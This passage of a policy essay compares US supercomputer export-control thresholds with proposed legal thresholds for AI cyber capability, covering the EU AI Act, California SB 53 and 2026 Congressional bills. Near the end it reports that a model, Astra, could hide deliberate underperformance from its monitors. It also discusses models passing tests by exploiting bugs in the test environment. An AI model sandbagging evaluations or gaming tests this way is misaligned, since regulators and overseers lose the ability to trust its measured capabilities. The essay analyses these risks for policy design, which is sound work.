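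Raising the limit did not make old machines less useful to a weapons designer. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22 fighter, which American engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. That rating was almost five times the 1992 limit, but less than half the 1996 limit for military buyers in tier 3.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. An index would have spared officials from renegotiating the thresholds every few years, but it would also have automatically lifted controls on faster machines, even if no one had checked what an adversary could do with them.

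### A threshold between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted a repeatable way to choose the threshold. They argued that controls make sense only if three premises hold: some important military problems require very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers.

The third premise gives a lower bound, which is the speed of the best computer that governments can no longer keep from hostile countries, either because those countries make it themselves or because so many dealers sell it. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new model reached that point about two years after its launch. The first premise gives the upper bound. For each military use, they asked practitioners for the least powerful machine that could do the job in a useful time.

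Let U(t) be the lower bound at time *t*, and let A be the requirement of the least demanding use that still lies above it. A workable threshold H satisfies

U(t) ≤ H ≤ A.

If H is below U(t), the government is trying to control machines that anyone can get. If H is above A, the government allows a use that it could still have prevented. Once U(t) rises past A, the government can no longer control that use, and the next more demanding use sets the upper bound.

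Goodman and colleagues found one group of research and weapons-design uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, starting at about 10,000 MTOPS, covered military operations such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles. The gaps in the table are based on their estimates and forecasts of the lower bound.

| Year | Lower bound | Gap below the 7,000 group | Gap below the 10,000 group |
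|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | None | 2,400 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | None | None |

The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers was at the top of the workable range in 1996, and the study expected computers that governments could not control to exceed it the following year. Basic nuclear-weapon design and code-breaking, the original reasons for the controls, could already be done with less computing power than governments could control. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power a given task required, which would lower the top of the range. Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating both ends of the range at least once a year.

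A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It found that uses that strongly met all three premises were becoming harder to identify.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The 1995 study gave little weight to clusters, in which many ordinary computers are linked to work on one problem. The rules rated each exported machine separately, so a buyer could import dozens of computers that needed no licence and link them. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that clusters made of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster of this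 type.

Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Clusters were easier to build than to operate, because users had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software would automate. Some problems also could not be split efficiently between machines. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match purpose-built supercomputers, but other Defense officials thought clustering had made all the controls ineffective. The State Department agreed with those officials and pointed out that US nuclear weapons laboratories were themselves moving to distributed systems.

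### The foreign availability test

Export law also contained an explicitly relative rule, called foreign availability. The Commerce Department could assess whether sources outside the United States offered items of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. This baseline covered only foreign supply, so it was narrower than the Stanford study's lower bound, which also included American computers that had become too common to control.

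The two baselines could support different limits. In 1998 GAO found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost there to foreign competitors. On that evidence, foreign competition had not made a limit of 2,000 MTOPS futile, even though, according to the Stanford study, machines more than twice that fast could not be controlled. GAO also objected that the study lacked evidence for its claims about which machines were uncontrollable. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration said that computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as the study had predicted.

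Congress added a separate requirement in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. Before raising the limit for tier 3, the President had to report on three things:

- how far other countries already supplied computers between the old limit and the new one
- every military use to which such computers could be put
- how those uses would affect US national security.

The first item is relative, while the other two concern what an adversary could do with the machines, regardless of who else sells them. Congress initially gave itself six months to consider each report, then cut this to 60 days in 2000.

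Commerce did not always use the formal foreign availability procedure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the department had not assessed foreign availability before the threshold rose to 190,000 MTOPS. Officials said that the computer industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said they lacked the resources for an assessment. Yet Commerce had rejected a similar case from makers of semiconductor equipment, even after they supplied evidence that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2000, senators had discussed a bill that would have exempted from licensing any item that met a definition of foreign availability or mass-market status. Such a law would have limited inconsistent decisions, but it would also have made it harder to keep a dangerous item under control.

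### The dispute over the 2002 increase

The figure of 190,000 MTOPS came from the approximate rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. An industry coalition had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. In his report to Congress that December, the President predicted that such servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys, an American company, was making one by May, so the foreign machines that the administration had raised the baseline to include did not exist.

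GAO's larger complaint was that the report barely addressed the two security questions. Computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. An Energy Department study had found that machines with an effective performance of just 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new limit on the market and on which computers it thought it could control, not on their military uses.

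The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough, and that the law's fixed criteria did not account for clustering and cheap, fast processors. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but said they did not undermine the main finding that "high performance computers can no longer be controlled effectively". Countries that couldn't import a large machine could build a cluster instead, even if some tasks took slightly longer.

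Both sides had a good point. An ineffective control may justify raising a threshold, because listing the dangerous uses of computers won't make the control work again. But the government still needed the list to prepare for adversaries with better computers. GAO had recommended in 2000 that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures were necessary, and the department had still not done so by 2006.

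The increase also put pressure on other governments. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinated export controls by consensus, and the other members still used a limit of 28,000. GAO said the unilateral change gave American exporters a competitive advantage. Commerce answered that it had only widened an exception to the licensing rule and that the formal American limit was still 28,000, but GAO considered the practical effect the same. Wassenaar's members agreed to raise their limit to 190,000 in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

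### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted calculations with short numbers, which cheap multimedia chips did well, and so could overstate a computer's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for military work.

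The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives vector processors three times the weight of others. If V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and N that of its other processors, both in trillions of calculations per second, its rating is

0.9V + 0.3N.

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector computer reached it at a peak speed of 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

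The formula was better at identifying the machines that worried officials, but the limit still rose as commercial computers improved. The bureau said that the limit of 0.75 took account of the clusters China had already built from commodity parts. It also expected a processor rated at 0.0384, about 20 of which would reach the limit, to be in production by the end of 2007. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. GAO again criticised the security analysis, and the Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical because computing changed too quickly. According to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the limit rose again following a Wassenaar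 decision in December 2009.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

For AI cyber capability, the lower bound can be the ability of the best open-weight model, and the upper bound the ability needed for the most damaging attacks. AISI's cyber ranges can replace MTOPS as the measure. An open-weight model has already completed the range called The Last Ones, so a ban on models with that ability would come too late. AISI has reported that only OpenAI's two Astra models have completed another range, Zero Energy, so a threshold there could still restrict an ability that attackers can't download. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, counting from Astra's release, attackers will be able to download a model with that ability by some point between January and April 2027.

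The export rules rated computers one at a time and did not account for what a buyer could do by clustering many of them. A test of one model in a single run can similarly miss what an attacker could achieve with dozens of cheap attempts or a team of agents. AI developers also have the same commercial reasons as computer makers to cite products that rivals will soon sell, and the Itanium forecast is a good reason to demand evidence that those products exist.

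The comparison is weaker on how the technology spreads. Officials could count computers, ask to inspect them and occasionally get one back. In 1997, a Sun Microsystems machine that had reached a Chinese military research institute was returned to the United States. Enforcement was still poor, and more than 700 checks in China were outstanding by 2002. With an open-weight model, however, recovery is impossible. A foreign manufacturer also needed time to produce enough computers to make American controls ineffective, whereas a single upload can make an AI model available to attackers worldwide. The lower bound for AI can therefore rise sharply in a day. Closed models are easier to control than exported computers were, because the developer can monitor customers and cut them off.

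MTOPS was also easier to measure than a model's hacking ability. Anyone with a computer's specification could calculate its MTOPS and get the same answer, which is also why AI laws that count the computing power used in training are attractive. No formula gives a model's hacking ability, so regulators have to test it, and the score depends on how they elicit the model's abilities. But a cyber range measures something much closer to the danger than MTOPS did, because MTOPS measured computing speed, which was useful for both designing weapons and forecasting the weather.

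A fast computer was also of little use without experts. The President's 2001 report argued that the machines newly freed from controls would therefore have little value to countries without experience of using them. An adversary needed the skill to exploit the technology, which is Goodman and colleagues' second premise, and this limited the number of buyers the government had to worry about. An AI model can supply much of the skill itself, so a cyber threshold has to account for small criminal groups and individual novices as well as states.

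## Whether a test result can serve as the legal measure

AI law's closest equivalent to MTOPS is the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both rely on this number, and neither uses a capture-the-flag or cyber-range score to decide when a model is too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let licensed assessors choose the tests.

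The texts also differ in what they compare a model with. The table includes the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Legal text | Baseline | Effect of other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-impact capabilities | The most advanced general-purpose models | A better model can take older ones out of the class |
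| Code, cyber offence | Not stated | Depends on the assessor |
| Code, "similarly safe" models | A reference model with accepted risks | None, until the developer picks a new reference |
| Code, exemption from security rules | Any downloadable model | Each stronger release exempts more models |
| SB 53, autonomous cyberattacks | None | None |
| SB 53, public information | Sources other than foundation models | None |
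| SB 1047, early draft | A world without the large models it covered | Only smaller models count |
| FRONTIER Act, help with cyber weapons | Publicly available assistance | Unclear |

### The EU's moving baseline

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the dangers their models pose, in addition to their other duties. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The baseline therefore rises as the most advanced models improve.

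Here, unlike under Amazon's threshold, an equally capable rival model doesn't help a developer, because both models still match the best and stay in the class. They can leave it only if a better model appears. Suppose two models have a time horizon of 10 hours and a third then reaches 20. On a strict reading, the first two no longer match the most advanced model, although their hacking ability hasn't changed.

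The European Commission accepts that the models in the class may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. That is a reasonable way to decide who must look for new dangers, since these tend to appear at the frontier. It would be a poor way to define a red line, because a model that can take over a hardened network doesn't become tolerable when a better one exists.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so an ageing model remains above it long after more advanced models have appeared.

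The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter want the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold and explore others based partly on capability. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Article 51 already provides for "indicators and benchmarks" and requires the Commission to supplement them when necessary, so the EU could probably add a cyber range test without passing a new Act.

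### Comparison with other models in the Code

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission has endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. This risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Both tests are relative, but the Code sets no baseline and no number for "significantly". Each company must fill this gap by defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation,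 and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Benchmark scores do have a legal effect elsewhere in the Code, where they can reduce a developer's duties. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, creates no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Its developer can then skip some requirements, such as independent external testing. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, who founded the non-profit SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it may not have to repeat all the work for the other two.

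This comparison guards against creeping risk better than most marginal-risk rules do. The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A developer therefore can't approve one model by comparison and then use it as the reference for a slightly stronger one. With a moving baseline, five small releases could each pass that way while the total risk kept growing. The developer must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, which normally rules out a competitor's closed model.

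The weak point of using benchmark scores as the legal measure is saturation. If the reference model scores 100% on a benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, no later model can score higher, even if it is much better at hacking. The Code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and letting other evidence of a difference override the scores.

Another clause uses open-weight models as the baseline. A company doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding a model achieves little if a thief could download a better one. But Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether "inferior" means weaker overall or weaker in every respect. A specialised hacking model might be worse than Kimi K3 at most tasks and still be worth stealing.

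The security rules also describe one type of attacker with rare precision. Companies must protect their models against, among others, groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. A legislator could use the same description to define the actor in an uplift threshold. Company policies mostly describe that actor only as "low-skilled" or "moderately skilled".

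### California's exclusion of AI from the baseline

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, takes a mostly absolute approach to cyber capability. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk can arise from a model that carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This holds even if criminals or other models could have done the same.

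The cyber clause leaves out most uplift because it requires the model to act without oversight. When a model coaches a novice through a break-in, for example, the human attacker is directing it. The law's weapons clause does cover assistance, but only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face are much closer to what the cyber clause describes, although that incident would also have to meet the law's requirements on harm.

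The developer's activities with the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, a standard with no numerical threshold. If a model finds a way into a network and a criminal does everything else, a court would have to decide whether that was enough. The proposed version of New York's RAISE Act had a narrower test, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

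SB 53 does make one comparison with what already exists. It excludes the risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a broad, adaptable model such as GPT or Claude). Another company's chatbot or an open-weight model therefore never counts as a public source, so the baseline can't rise just because more models give the same answer. It can still rise indirectly. If someone posts a model-written attack guide on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now the source. The exclusion covers only information, so it offers little help to the developer of a model that carries out attacks by itself.

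The early draft of SB 1047 was more openly relative. Its test was whether certain harms, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to a model covered by the bill. The baseline excluded every covered model, not just the one under review, so two frontier developers could not have used each other's models as an excuse. It still included smaller models, so it would have risen as they improved. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as the weaker sequel to that bill.

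SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on this approach, in which companies implement and publish safety frameworks. In California, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so one that wrote "three of ten runs on Zero Energy" into its framework would be legally bound by that score. The developer could later change the number, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

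### The 2026 bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and its duties depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text repeats California's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and its exclusion for public information (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It also covers help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help "is not publicly available".

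The last phrase could undo the exclusion's careful wording. Suppose an open-weight model and a new closed model give the same help with a cyber weapon. The exclusion doesn't protect the closed model's developer, because the public source is a foundation model. But the developer could argue that the help is publicly available, so the clause never applied. If a court agreed, every open-weight release would raise the baseline. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the clause would rule out that argument.

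The July bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest developers would also need an assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization". Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a plan for keeping them up to date. A new Commerce Department official would license the organisations and would have to revoke a licence if technology made the holder's methods obsolete. The same official could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, which is awkward because better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

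None of the bills in Congress had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the planned release would itself trigger a review. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing that limit would require an agreed measure of capability, so the government would again face all the difficulties of choosing a test.

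### How OpenAI turns legal duties into tiers

The law requires OpenAI to set its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for SB 53 and the Code, divides cyber risk into three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Partly relative |
| 2 | Gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing bottlenecks to larger operations | Relative |
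| 3 | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, unaided | Almost wholly absolute |

Tier 2 closely follows the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but adds an actor, the small organisation. Tier 3 has the same two conditions as the Critical level. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", as the Code requires, but the published document contains no scores. It refers to performance levels that OpenAI set in advance for its automated tests, but the decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

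OpenAI judged in September that Astra was Critical, which should also put it in Tier 3, the highest in this scheme. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs to write a fourth unless it already has one. The full version of its European framework may include a fourth tier, since OpenAI describes this document as a public summary.

### A hypothetical clause

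A legislator who wanted more certainty could write the score into the law:

> No developer may release a model that completes version 1 of range R in at least 3 of 10 runs, using no more than 100 million tokens per run.

Under this rule, small differences in test results can determine whether a model is legal. If R were The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview, with three successes, would be illegal, and Kimi K3, with one, would be legal. GPT-5.5 would be legal based on the results originally reported but illegal based on the figure AISI gave in May. With only ten runs, luck would decide many close cases. A model with a true success rate of 20% would cross the line in about a third of tests.

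The clause would also need to specify the model's tools, its starting access, whether its safeguards are on and whether exploiting a bug in the test counts as completing the range. Even then, a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be legal. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply early and that outsiders can verify. A range score is hard to apply early, but it could be easy to verify if the regulator has access to the model.

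Repeating the test creates an opportunity to cheat. A model with a true success rate of 30% stays under the limit in 38% of ten-run tests. If its developer secretly ran the test three times and submitted the lowest score, that score would have a 76% chance of being under the limit. A hostile regulator could run the test ten times on a model with a true success rate of 10% and have a 52% chance of at least one result over the limit. The law should therefore name an independent tester, fix the number of runs in advance and count them all.

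Keeping the test secret is harder to reconcile with the rule of law. Companies need to know what the law forbids, but if the regulator publishes the range, its solution will end up in training data. The regulator could publish the specification (the number of machines, the defences and the objective) and keep the network itself secret, much as learner drivers know the rules of a driving test but not the route. A developer whose model failed would also need a way to challenge the result. It would want to find flaws like AISI's misconfigured router in Zero Energy, so an expert acting for it should be able to inspect the network in confidence.

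Under this clause a high score counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to test with poor tools and weak prompts. The model might also underperform without the developer's involvement, and it would need to fail only eight of the ten runs to stay below the threshold. OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors. Under the Code, companies should match the elicitation skills of likely attackers, reduce the risk of deception by the model and give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. These are sensible requirements for a statute too, but they can't guarantee that a low score reflects what the model can do.

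Once most new models can complete range R, the clause will ban most new models. A red line is meant to do this if the ability is intolerable, but if better defences have made the ability harmless, the legislator will have to repeal the clause, so it needs a review date. Open-weight models may need a lower pass mark from the start, because anyone who downloads one can make repeated attempts.

Ten runs would cost about $4,300 in computing at the median cost of Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a modest sum even for a small developer. Staff would cost more, since the Code expects evaluators to have, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Building a range took AISI and its contractors five months. If the regulator built and ran the range, a small company would mainly have to hand over its model.

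Most small companies shouldn't have to put their models through the full test. OpenAI's governance framework says that some of its automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, although a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. Hard, realistic tests can help confirm the capability, but failing one doesn't rule it out. A law could therefore exempt models that fail an easy, well-run test, restrict those that complete the cyber range, and have experts examine the rest.

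### Four ways to use a score

The clause defines a forbidden model by its test score. The score could instead create a presumption that the developer may rebut, or be one piece of evidence for experts to weigh. The test could also be on a list that a regulator keeps up to date. The choice affects the verdict on two hypothetical models. Model X completes the range in two of ten runs, but specialists have seen it break into a fully updated browser without help. Model Y completes the range in four runs, each time by exploiting a bug in the test environment.

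| Role of the score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Legal | Banned |
| Rebuttable presumption | Legal unless the regulator proves the danger | Banned until the developer proves the bug |
| Test on an updated list | Legal unless the list includes a browser test | Banned until the regulator repairs the test |
| Evidence for experts | Probably banned | Probably legal |

Using the score as a definition gets both models wrong. But it holds every company to the same rule, and officials can't bend it for a favoured firm or give way to lobbying, which matters a great deal when the penalty is a ban. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter are sympathetic to capability-based thresholds, though they don't suggest that one score should decide. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, rejects fixed rules altogether. He argued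 in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than law.

A rebuttable presumption keeps much of the speed and lets the developer of Model Y correct the mistake. It also puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the model best. The EU already treats training compute this way. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a related two-stage approach, in which assessors use compute to decide which models to examine and then compare their benchmark results with a reference model's.

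Rebutting the presumption is difficult for a developer. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a company must show that its model poses no systemic risk, and that good safeguards are not enough. Showing that dangerous abilities won't emerge later can be very hard, and the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced. The Code's chairs have asked for a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption. A cyber law could make rebuttal easier by listing acceptable grounds, such as a faulty cyber range, leaked solutions or a shortcut through the test environment.

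Freedman instead prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, which is close to the July FRONTIER Act. Either verifiers or officials can keep a list of tests up to date, replacing saturated tests and adding new ones after an incident. But if developers choose their own verifier, they have a reason to pick a lenient one. The bill's threat to revoke licences reduces this problem only if someone notices the leniency in time.

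Replacing an old range with a harder one could also weaken the threshold, as with Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. The law should therefore require each new test to restrict every model that the old one restricted, unless the regulator publishes evidence that those models are no longer dangerous. The regulator needs enough skilled staff to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a federal testing requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the capacity to carry it out. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

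OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum both favour judgement based on all the evidence. Only this design reliably catches Model X. This matters in practice because some of the strongest evidence about GPT-6 Astra came from open-ended work by specialists, not from a standard test. However, outsiders can't predict the decision or easily check it, especially when the experts work for the developer, as they do at OpenAI.

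Public authorities can exercise the same judgement. Under Article 51, the Commission can decide to classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, including after an alert from a scientific panel. A cyber law could combine this power with a presumption based on a range score. Model Y's developer could then present its evidence of the bug, and the regulator could restrict Model X despite its low score. In both cases, the regulator should have to publish its reasons, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.
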